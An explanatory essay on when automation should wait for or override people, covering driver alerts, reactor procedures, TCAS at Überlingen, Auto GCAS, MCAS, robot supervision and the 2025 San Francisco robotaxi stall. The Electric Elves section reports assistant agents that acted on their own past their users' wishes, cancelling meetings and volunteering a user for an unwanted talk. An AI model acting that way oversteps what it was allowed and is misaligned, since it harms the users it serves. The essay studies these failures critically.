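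The driver's one advantage in this model is braking harder, at 0.5 g. At 36 km/h that shortens the braking distance by about 2.5 metres, which the car covers in a quarter of a second. A driver who takes longer than that to respond therefore needs more road to stop than a system that brakes immediately. The only reason to wait for the driver is that the alert may be false, and braking suddenly for no reason can cause a collision with the car behind.

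Inagaki and colleagues also measured how quickly 20 students in a driving simulator responded to emergencies. They took 1.62 seconds on average before they had an alert, and 1.29 seconds after they had experienced several correct ones. When the alert then failed to sound, they took 2.63 seconds, a full second longer than before they had it. On these averages, the alert would speed up responses overall as long as it missed fewer than about one emergency in four, although people who saw that many misses would probably stop relying on it. Half of the students had a second missed alert straight after the first and responded in 1.73 seconds, so the first miss had made them more vigilant. However, the students' ratings of the alert recovered quickly once it worked again, and the researchers concluded that cars need a technical backup for inattentive drivers.

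### A burst tube in a nuclear reactor

An operator handling a fault in an industrial plant may have more than a few seconds, but also has to follow a long procedure. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant, which he developed with Furukawa and Niwa. The emergency procedure has seven steps, each with several parts, such as ordering a valve to close, operating it and checking its position. They compared three levels of automation under various assumptions about how reliable the operator and the automation were.

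| Level of automation | What the operator can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5, management by consent | Must approve before the automation acts | Best on neither measure |
| 6, management by exception | Can veto within a set time | Shortest expected time to finish |
| 7 | Learns of the action afterwards | Lowest mental workload |

Surprisingly, level 6 was faster than level 7, which leaves no time for a veto. Vetoes may have prevented mistakes that would have taken longer to correct. The result for level 5 is easier to understand, since every approval takes up the operator's time and may delay the next task. But the simulation calculated workload from a theory of how tasks compete for attention and did not measure it in real operators. It also had no condition in which operators did the whole procedure by hand.

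Letting operators call in the automation when they need it keeps them in charge, but an overloaded operator may put this off, as with the aids for robot supervisors. Inagaki reviews some laboratory evidence that supports this concern. Harris and colleagues found that tired people were less likely to switch on automation when they should have, and that letting the computer switch it on could work better when workload changed suddenly. Hancock, Arthur and Caird, however, reported that people managed resources more efficiently when they could decide for themselves whether to automate a separate tracking task. A sudden plant fault is more like the situation Harris and colleagues studied.

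Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, argued more generally against always keeping a person in control of large, complex systems. His analysis includes operators who distrust the warning system or misunderstand what is happening while the plant's condition keeps changing. A distrustful operator may be right to check an alarm, but during a fast-developing fault the delay could do more harm than acting on a false alarm.

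Operators may not accept automation that takes authority away from them, even if it makes a plant safer. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, treat this as an open question and analyse how far people trust such automation. An operator who does not trust it may try to undo its actions, losing the time it saved.

### Office agents that asked busy people

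Unlike pilots and reactor operators, who are at their controls, office workers may be anywhere when an automated system requires a decision from them. In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California gave themselves software assistants in a project called Electric Elves. Each assistant, called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, rescheduled its user's meetings, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch. It could ask the user questions on a computer screen or handheld device.

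*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how the first version of Friday failed. Friday learned from past examples which action its user would prefer and when the user would want to decide personally. When it concluded that the user would want to decide, it asked and waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues wasted time turning up for meetings because the user had not answered and Friday had told them nothing.

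The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted by itself. This helped, but after they put the system into continuous use it made some dramatic mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired.
- One meeting moved almost 50 times, because a Friday kept postponing it by five minutes.
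- The Friday that had cancelled the meeting with the director also volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The time limit solved the problem of users not replying, but it also forced Friday to make decisions it was bad at. Cancelling the research meeting was much worse than making people wait another five minutes. The limit was also the same for all decisions and all users, although reply times varied widely. Users replied in about five minutes on average when the question appeared on their office computer, and in about an hour when it went to a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation.

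### Asking, buying time and acting

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with strategies, which are planned sequences of actions. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user didn't answer, and then make the decision itself if there was still no answer. Postponing a meeting annoys the other participants, but it gives the user more time to reply before people gather in the room.

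To choose between strategies, the researchers estimated how good each possible decision-maker's choice would be, how likely a reply was at each moment, how the harm from waiting grew, and how much harm a postponement would do. Some of the values they calculated are below, and higher is better.

| Meeting and location of the user | Friday decides immediately | Friday asks and waits indefinitely | Friday asks, then decides at the best time |
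|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −200,000 trillion | 14.6 |

The enormous negative numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because they come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. But the order of the strategies makes sense. For a small meeting, it was worth asking even a user who was away, as long as Friday eventually decided by itself. For a large meeting with an absent user, asking added nothing, presumably because Friday could wait for so little time that a reply was very unlikely.

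Postponing the meeting while waiting made little difference in these calculations. It raised the value from 41.9 to 42.05 for a small meeting with the user in the office, and lowered it from 31.4 to 28.0 with the user away. Scerri and colleagues found that delaying a meeting to allow more time for a reply helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a prompt user doesn't need the extra time and one who is unlikely to reply probably won't use it. In practice Friday often postponed meetings before asking, because it could also learn from the user's movements in the meantime.

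The final system worked out a plan covering 2,800 possible situations for each meeting. The plan penalised each further postponement more heavily and ruled out a fourth, which prevented a repeat of the meeting that moved almost 50 times. As the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday asked its user in more situations at first, then in fewer. When the penalty was low, Friday had little need to ask because its mistakes about when the user would arrive did little harm. When the penalty was very high, asking was too risky because the user might not reply.

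Ten people used the Elves heavily from June to December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings moved or did not take place, and Friday usually made the change by itself in at least half of those cases. The system never repeated the serious mistakes of the earlier version. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the system on themselves and did not compare it with a group that managed meetings without assistants. They also say that it is hard to judge from users' opinions whether Friday's decisions were the best possible.

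The users also changed their behaviour. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Others set limits, such as forbidding Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, or to act on its own when they were in their office at meeting time, because they knew they would answer. Such limits let people easily correct a wrong estimate of how quickly they reply.

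### How long to wait

A simple rule for the deadline follows from Scerri and colleagues' formula for the value of asking first and acting later. Suppose the person answers at a constant rate $\lambda$, so the average reply time is $1/\lambda$ seconds, and the answer is worth $G$ more than the automation's decision. In the basic cost rule, each second of waiting had a constant cost $c$, but here the cost per second, $c(t)$, rises with the time $t$ since the request.

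During the next short moment $dt$, the chance of an answer is $\lambda\,dt$, so waiting gains $\lambda G\,dt$ on average. It costs $c(t)\,dt$. The automation should therefore keep waiting as long as

$$\lambda G > c(t)$$

and act by itself when the two sides are equal. If $G$ is 6 and the cost per second is $0.02t$, the best deadline is

$$t^* = \frac{\lambda G}{0.02} = 300\lambda$$

A person who replies in 20 seconds on average has a $\lambda$ of 0.05, which gives a deadline of 15 seconds. For a person who takes 60 seconds on average, the deadline is 5 seconds.

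| Average reply time | Best deadline | Chance of a reply before it | Average gain from asking | Average gain from waiting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 15 s | 53% | 1.8 | −2 |
| 60 s | 5 s | 8% | 0.2 | −66 |

The gains are relative to acting immediately and do not subtract any loss from interrupting the person. The slower person gets less time because each second of waiting is only a third as likely to bring an answer, while it does just as much harm.

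The rule shows how long to wait after asking, but the automation should ask only if the average gain is greater than the harm from the interruption. If that harm is 1, the automation should ask only the faster person. If the harm is 3, as in the first example of the cost rule, it should ask neither person.

How long the automation should wait depends heavily on how the waiting cost changes over time. If every second costs the same, the automation should either wait indefinitely or not wait at all, because after a minute of silence the prospects are the same as at the start. With a constant cost of 0.2 per second, it should wait indefinitely for the faster person ($\lambda G$ is 0.3) and not at all for the slower one (0.1). Scerri and colleagues point out the first of these cases, that a machine which has handed over a decision should sometimes never take it back. If instead the cost per second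 doubles every minute, doubling the value of the person's answer extends the deadline by only one minute.

The same calculation gives the value of postponing the event. Suppose that the faster person has not replied after 15 seconds, and that the automation can postpone the event so that the penalty for waiting returns to its level 10 seconds earlier. The new deadline is 25 seconds after the request, and the extra time is worth about 0.85 on average. If a postponement harms the other participants by more than that, the automation should decide at 15 seconds instead.

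### When the waiting rule fails

The assumption of a constant reply rate is the easiest to break. For example, an operator who is landing a drone may be unable to reply for 10 seconds, but will then do so in about 2 seconds. The reply rate is zero at the moment of the request, so the rule would have the automation act immediately. Yet with the same $G$ and waiting cost, waiting for this operator gains about 4.5 on average. The automation has to predict when the operator will be free, so it needs some information about what they are doing.

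Scerri and colleagues note that an assistant that emails a question may not know whether the user has read it. If there is a 50% chance that the person with a 20-second average is away from the desk and will not reply at all, the best deadline falls from 15 seconds to about 6, because each second without a reply makes it more likely that the person is away. A device that signals whether somebody has seen the request would let the automation wait for those who have and move on quickly from those who haven't. Reply rates also fall when several machines ask the same person at once, so a deadline that suits one robot may be wrong for a fleet.

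The rule is also wrong if late answers are worse answers. A person who replies after 14 seconds may have spent 12 of them on something else and two on the question. Suppose that the value of the answer starts at 6 and falls by 0.2 every second. For the faster person, the condition for waiting becomes

$$0.05\,(6 - 0.2t) > 0.02t$$

and the best deadline drops from 15 seconds to 10. A visible countdown could make this worse by encouraging people to answer before they have looked properly. To find out, a designer would have to record how accurate replies are at different delays, because the average accuracy of all replies hides the difference.

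As a meeting approached, users of the Elves could judge more accurately whether they would be on time, so it occasionally made sense for Friday to delay its question. Scerri and colleagues' system could do this, but it treated every reply as correct, even if the user had just clicked a button to dismiss the question.

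## Aircraft collision avoidance when the person is overloaded

Two airliners on a collision course may have less than a minute to avoid each other, and the air traffic controller responsible for them may be busy with something else. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working collision-avoidance system. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes the last minutes before the collision almost second by second.

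### One controller at two workstations

The air traffic control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest, as controllers there had done on quiet nights for years with management's knowledge. The other worked with one assistant, who was not qualified to direct aircraft.

The controller handled the Boeing and the Tupolev at one workstation and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen's regional airport at the neighbouring one. The workstations used different radio frequencies and showed the radar picture at different scales, and he had to move between them to talk to the pilots. Pilots on one frequency could not hear those on the other, so they sometimes called him at the same time.

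Technicians were changing the computer system that night and had put the radar into a fallback mode. It still showed the aircraft, but not the usual visual warning when two were on converging paths, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know that the warning was unavailable, and nothing on his screen showed that it was. In the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, pilots looked at the gauges more often when they knew that their alarm missed failures, but this controller had no such reason to check.

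The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup system had a fault, so he lost time trying to phone Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose equipment had warned them of the danger, tried to phone Zurich eleven times but could not get through.

The BFU concluded that the controller could generally have handled three aircraft safely. His task load was low, but his workload was high because of the two workstations and the telephone problems. Someone who judged his situation only by the number of aircraft would have thought he had time to spare.

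| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | The warning system in Karlsruhe detects the conflict |
| 103 | Last chance for a normal descent that keeps the required distance |
| 50 | The onboard systems alert both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The onboard systems issue "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing |
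| 32 | An audible warning sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices it |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |

After the controller saw that the Tupolev was descending, he considered the problem solved and returned to the Airbus.

### Two plans that could each have worked

The onboard Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) receives signals from transponders, radio devices on nearby aircraft that report information such as altitude. Every second, it recalculates the time until another aircraft reaches its closest point. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS alerts the crew to the other aircraft when that point is 48 seconds away. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

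The computers in the two aircraft coordinate their advisories, so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The Boeing was slightly lower than the Tupolev, so it got "descend", to keep the two flight paths from crossing. A pilot, not TCAS, flies the manoeuvre, and has to switch off the autopilot and start to climb or descend within five seconds.

The Tupolev's crew had already started down when the collision avoidance system told them to climb, just as the controller was finishing his instruction to descend. A copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out the contradiction. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then repeated his instruction, which seemed to confirm it. He also told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

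The Boeing's captain began to follow TCAS about two seconds after the advisory. He was alone at the controls because his copilot was in the lavatory, and the radio frequency was soon busy with the controller's messages to the Tupolev. The crew could not report their descent until 23 seconds after the advisory, and the controller missed the report because the Airbus was calling on the other frequency. The Boeing and the Tupolev were now descending at similar rates. They were closing at about 365 metres per second in the dark, so neither crew could judge the other's height by eye until it was too late.

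According to the BFU, the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. But simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed at a safe vertical distance if both crews had accurately followed the first TCAS advisories.

The next table shows why the combination failed by giving rough vertical distances between the aircraft at the crossing point. The distances are based on the assumptions that an aircraft following TCAS changes height at 1,500 feet per minute after a five-second delay, and that the Tupolev otherwise descends about 1,100 feet, as it actually did.

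| | Tupolev climbs, following TCAS | Tupolev stays level | Tupolev descends, following the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing descends, following TCAS | about 1,500 ft | about 700 ft | collision |
| Boeing stays level | about 700 ft | almost none | about 1,100 ft |

A crew that ignores its TCAS advisory and stays level still benefits from the other crew's manoeuvre, but a crew that moves in the opposite direction to its advisory follows the other aircraft and cancels out the distance the other crew is creating. TCAS had coordinated the two advisories with each other but not with the controller's instruction, and the controller did not know about the advisories.

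Either the automation's plan or the controller's would have worked alone, but combining them was fatal. This does not show that the controller was as dependable as TCAS, because he noticed the conflict a minute too late for a normal descent and might have missed it entirely with one more phone call.

TCAS can reverse its advisories when a crew goes the wrong way. The version on these aircraft did so only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended too close together to meet this condition. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and Eurocontrol calculated that it would have produced a reversal. The aircraft would then have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new advisory.

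### Giving TCAS priority over the controller

The rules in 2002 did not make clear enough what the Tupolev's captain should do. Since 1997, the International Civil Aviation Organization's training objectives had said that a pilot with conflicting instructions should follow the resolution advisory (quoted in ICAO, 2002). But ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also described following the controller's instructions correctly as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. The Tupolev's crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had, but their exercises did not include a controller who contradicted the advisory.

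Albright (2012) describes an earlier warning from January 2001, when two aircraft carrying a total of 677 people nearly collided over Japan in almost identical circumstances.

In August 2002, ICAO asked its member states to take urgent action so that pilots would never manoeuvre against a collision-avoidance advisory, even if a controller told them to. It then amended its operating procedures for use from 2003, requiring pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall and ground-proximity warnings still take precedence.

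One reason for this order of priority is that the controller may not know about the advisory. Another is that the controller's radar picture can be out of date. In Zurich, it refreshed every 12 seconds, in which time an aircraft descending at 2,500 feet per minute drops 500 feet. FlightGlobal reports safety advice that pilots should trust the onboard system first for the same reason.

Another reason, which would apply even with better radar, is that the controller's average error rate is misleading here, as it is for cases that a machine refers to its operator. TCAS issues an advisory only when two aircraft have come dangerously close, which often means that the controller has already made a mistake or is overloaded.

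Pilots rarely have better information than TCAS in this situation, so the objection that this rule removes their judgement is weaker here than it would be in some others. ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that caused the advisory. More importantly, the right manoeuvre for one crew depends on what the other crew does, and they have no time to discuss it, so two sensible crews who each use their own judgement may choose the same direction.

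Once a pilot reported an advisory, controllers had to stop giving instructions that would change the aircraft's path, but this rule still depended on them hearing the report. BFU recommended that ICAO start developing a way to send advisories to controllers automatically.

Under the amended rule, pilots must obey TCAS advisories. This resembles level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, except that level 4 leaves the person free to ignore the recommendation. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre but has very little part in the decision. The arrangement works only if pilots respond quickly and in the right direction. Sending advisories directly to the autopilot would remove the pilot's delay, although a captain who trusted the controller could still switch the autopilot off.

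### A fighter aircraft that pulls itself up

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the forces in a fast turn can make a fighter pilot black out, and combat can overload pilots or fix their attention on a target. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore takes evasive action itself instead of relying on the pilot to follow advice.

The system uses the aircraft's position and a stored digital terrain map to determine whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine reports that the system saved its first pilot during a steep strafing attack, activating at the "very last possible second".

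It has also recovered aircraft whose pilots had passed out. Popular Science describes two cases, in which the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke up during the pull-up and helped complete it.

A simplified calculation shows what "the last possible moment" means. Suppose an aircraft dives at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, takes $t$ seconds to respond, and then pulls up at $n$ times the acceleration due to gravity, $g$. The height it needs is roughly

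$$h = v\,t\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)\,g}$$

A diving aircraft loses height before the pull-up starts and during it. At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up takes about 140 metres. If the automation needs one second to respond, it can wait until the aircraft is about 240 metres above the ground. A pilot who needs three seconds to respond must receive the warning at about 440 metres.

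Automation can react faster than a pilot, so a warning for the pilot has to come earlier than an automatic response, when it is more likely to be false. A pilot attacking a ground target may deliberately dive through 440 metres and pull up in time, but hardly anyone would choose to continue the dive below 240 metres. The automation's speed therefore also makes it more accurate, because it can wait until the pilot's intentions matter much less.

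Auto GCAS acts so late that its designers seem to have prioritized staying out of the pilot's way over a comfortable safety margin. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can also override the system. The pilot has to act only to stop Auto GCAS, whereas TCAS relies on the pilot to carry out the avoidance maneuver.

The system cannot detect an obstacle that is missing from its stored map, and if its position were wrong, it would compare against the wrong piece of ground. It also does nothing about other aircraft and cannot help an aircraft too damaged to pull up.

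The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This official source is undated but mentions the system's introduction on the F-35 in 2019. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved.

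The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which pilots fly a working F-16 into the ground, but this is an estimate, not a measured success rate. The individual cases are good evidence, especially those with unconscious pilots, who would almost certainly have died without the system. It is less certain that every distracted pilot would have crashed. A count of saves also doesn't show how often the system pulls up unnecessarily.

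### Conditions for acting at the last moment

TCAS and Auto GCAS have five things in common that make it reasonable to take the decision away from the person:

- The task is narrow. Each system deals with one kind of collision and leaves the rest of the flight to the crew.
- The danger is measurable. Distance, height and speed are enough to predict most collisions, without any need to guess what somebody intends.
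- The deadline is short, so a busy person may not respond in time.
- A safe action is known in advance, such as pulling up or moving apart vertically.
- A needless activation does little harm compared with a collision.

The last condition allows the automation to act even when it is far from certain. Let $p$ be the probability that a collision will happen without intervention, $L$ the loss from a collision and $k$ the loss from a needless manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre always works, the automation should act when

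$$pL > (1-p)\,k$$

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, the automation should act when $p$ is above about 0.01%. Even then, it should leave the pilot in charge until the last moment when a pull-up is still possible, because the pilot may recover. It should then act without asking. In terms of the waiting rule from the office assistants, waiting does almost no harm before that moment and enormous harm after it. Inagaki's take-off analysis gave the computer authority close to V1 for much the same reason.

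Auto GCAS and TCAS meet the fourth condition to different degrees. The safety of an Auto GCAS pull-up depends on one aircraft, because the ground does not move. A TCAS climb is reliably safe only if the other crew does not climb too. TCAS therefore needs coordination between aircraft and a strict rule that pilots obey it, while Auto GCAS can let the pilot override it.

### MCAS and the faulty sensor

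The Boeing 737 MAX had software that also acted without the pilots' approval. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. Incorrect sensor readings on two flights led to crashes off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concerns both crashes.

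MCAS had a narrow task, but it failed the other conditions or met them only in part:

| Condition | Auto GCAS | MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable danger | Compares position with stored terrain | Relied on one sensor, which could fail |
| Short deadline | Acts when a pull-up is about to become impossible | Acted without any such deadline on the accident flights |
| Known safe action | Pulls away from the ground | Pushed the nose down, which is dangerous near the ground |
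| Harm from a needless activation | Usually small | Potentially fatal, especially when repeated |

MCAS was particularly dangerous because it acted repeatedly. It forced the nose down again and again over Ethiopia, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, whereas a needless pull-up normally leaves an F-16 higher than before and gives the pilot more time to respond. Each MCAS activation relied on the same false reading, so the later ones were no better justified than the first. An automatic system should have to check its evidence against an independent source before it acts again.

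The aircraft's safety assessment also relied on pilots to correct MCAS quickly if it activated by mistake. The NTSB found that these assumptions did not match what the crews experienced, which included several alarms and alerts at once. According to NTSB findings quoted in Aerospace America, these increased the pilots' workload, and the combination did not prompt them to carry out the right procedure immediately. The NTSB's report left judgment of the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

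MCAS therefore acted without the crew's approval but relied on them to correct its mistakes. This resembles management by exception, but the crew had to work out what was happening before they could stop it. The cost rule treats the automation's error rate and the person's workload as separate quantities, but here the failure that made MCAS act wrongly also overloaded the crew.

The effect on safety can be very large. As an invented example, suppose a sensor fails in this way on one flight in a million. If pilots fail to recover from one in 1,000 of these failures, as they might in a calm simulator test, there is one crash per billion flights. If they fail to recover from one in five when several alarms sound at once, there is one crash per five million flights. The second crash rate is 200 times as high, even though the sensor's failure rate is the same.

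Boeing responded by revising MCAS to use both of the aircraft's sensors (Air101, 2019). Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one. When they disagree, the software can safely stop acting only if the crew can fly the aircraft without it. The NTSB also recommended testing how pilots respond to all the alerts a failure might produce. A test with a single, clearly labelled fault would measure pilots' error rate when they are much less busy.

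## Robotaxis and drones waiting for a remote supervisor

Unlike an aircraft in a dive, a driverless car that cannot decide what to do can stop and wait for a person. Stopping is usually safe enough for a single car on a quiet street. It also lets a company put one remote supervisor in charge of many vehicles, as long as few of them need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and robotaxis stood at junctions while their requests for help waited in a queue.

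### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate how many robots one person can manage from two quantities. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long a person then needs to bring it back to its best performance. The maximum number of robots, or fan-out, is

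$$\text{fan-out} = 1 + \frac{NT}{IT}$$

If each robot works for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, one person can supervise four robots, a fan-out of 4. While the first robot works unattended, the person can help the other three for 20 seconds each and return to the first when its 60 seconds are up.

For a team of different robots, each robot's neglect time must be at least as long as the sum of the others' interaction times. Suppose three robots each need 20 seconds of help, and one can work alone for 60 seconds and the other two for 30. One person can't help all three in time, even though their average neglect time of 40 seconds suggests a fan-out of 3. Helping two robots takes 40 seconds, by which time a robot with a neglect time of 30 seconds has needed help for 10.

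Neglect time depends on the performance the designer will accept. An unattended robot's performance tends to decline gradually, so a stricter standard shortens the neglect time and reduces the fan-out. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings, because a robot gets into difficulty sooner in a cluttered building than in an empty corridor.

### Measuring neglect with distracted people

To measure these times, Crandall and colleagues had forty students guide a simulated robot through mazes. Whenever a student finished with the robot, the software blocked access to it for a while, and the student guided a second robot or did two-digit sums. The researchers recorded how fast the robot approached its goal, as a share of the fastest possible rate.

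Students controlled the robot by steering it with a joystick, telling it what to do at the next junction, or giving it a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots with waypoints were still performing at about 40% of capacity, while the others were at or near zero. Joystick robots recovered fastest once the student returned, but they needed almost constant attention to average even 30% of capacity.

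The researchers repeated the measurements with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight students played Tetris as the other task. Performance again fell less under neglect when students used waypoints. But while students were paying attention, the robot performed better when they told it what to do at each junction, partly because its estimate of its own position was imprecise and it could misplace the waypoints. Waypoints had been the better method overall in the simulator, so a designer should measure fan-out on the real machine.

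Crandall and colleagues then tested whether measurements of individual robots could predict how well one person would manage three. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people and had 24 other people guide teams of three simulated robots to nine goals. Predicted completion times were close to actual times in simple mazes, but in complex mazes, teams with two or three of the less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted.

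Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, explain that the overloaded operators had stopped helping each robot in turn and instead spread the robots across the maze, guided whichever was closest to a new goal and ignored the rest. This worked because any robot could collect any goal. The predictions still ranked the teams almost correctly, so they are useful for choosing between designs. But they assume that each robot's performance is independent of the others'. That assumption made the predictions too pessimistic in the maze, and it could easily make them too optimistic on a road, where one stopped car can block the next.

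### Waiting for someone to notice

The basic formula also assumes that the person turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting time, $WT$:

$$\text{fan-out} = 1 + \frac{NT}{IT + WT}$$

If a robot can work for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of a person's time, one person can supervise four robots. This number, called the fan-out, falls to 2.5 if each robot also waits 20 seconds for help. A robot may wait because the person is busy with another robot or has not noticed that it needs help.

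To find out which matters more, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with flying or military experience, each supervise four simulated drones on an attack mission. The drones flew their routes by themselves, but the operator had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. This occurred seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

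- a table of times and targets
- a graphical timeline with the same information
- the timeline, with recommendations for avoiding busy periods
- the timeline, with management by exception, in which drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds

Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds in queues. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all delay, including the time operators spent solving problems, in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The drones therefore waited mostly because the operator did not know that anything was wrong, rather than because the operator was busy.

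Including these delays lowered the calculated fan-out by 36% to 67% in the harder session. The reduction was smallest with management by exception, which automated arming and firing but still left the operator to notice when a plan had gone wrong. People who received the recommendations became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. With only three people per version, the differences between versions are uncertain. Everyone supervised four drones, so the experiment did not test whether they would have done better with two.

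A simple alert may remove much of this delay. In an experiment that Goodrich and colleagues describe, 16 people guided a robot while doing sums, and the robot sometimes got stuck. Without an alert, people were significantly slower to deal with a stuck robot if it had been following waypoints than if they had been steering it. When a sound and a flashing icon alerted them, this difference disappeared. A robotaxi that calls for help gives its supervisor a similar alert, so its waiting time comes mostly from the queue.

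### Queues below the theoretical limit

The formula treats both kinds of waiting alike, even though only one wastes the supervisor's time. When a stopped robot waits 20 seconds for help, the supervisor loses 20 seconds of working time if they were idle and hadn't noticed the robot, but none if they were helping another one.

In the example with a fan-out of 4, one person could serve a fifth robot if each robot waited 20 seconds for help, but the fifth robot would not increase output. Four robots that each work for 60 seconds out of every 80 produce as much as five that each work for 60 seconds out of every 100, because in both cases an average of three robots are working at any moment.

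Those figures assume perfect timing. In the next table, neglect and interaction times still average 60 and 20 seconds but vary randomly, following exponential distributions.

| Robots per person | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for help | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 5 s | 1.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 12 s | 2.0 |
| 4 | 79% | 21 s | 2.4 |
| 5 | 89% | 32 s | 2.7 |
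| 8 | 99% | 81 s | 3.0 |

With four robots, the average wait is 21 seconds even though the person is idle a fifth of the time, because robots sometimes need help at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit here is three robots. This calculation assumes that each robot needs help independently of the others.

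### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, uses remote assistance agents to advise its cars, not to steer them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents respond to requests from the driving software, which can reject their advice, and they do not watch the cars continuously. But a car that had requested advice on whether it could cross a junction would wait for the reply, so in practice this was close to management by consent.

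Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published a few days after the outage, explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

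In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) gives its own account of the day:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cope without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have power cuts |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down |
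| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Together, these stops lasted at least 53 hours. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour.

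KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county's transport authority, SFCTA, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure seems to be the number of stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

At least three of the stalled cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at an electrical substation that had caused the outage. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its response to hotline calls.

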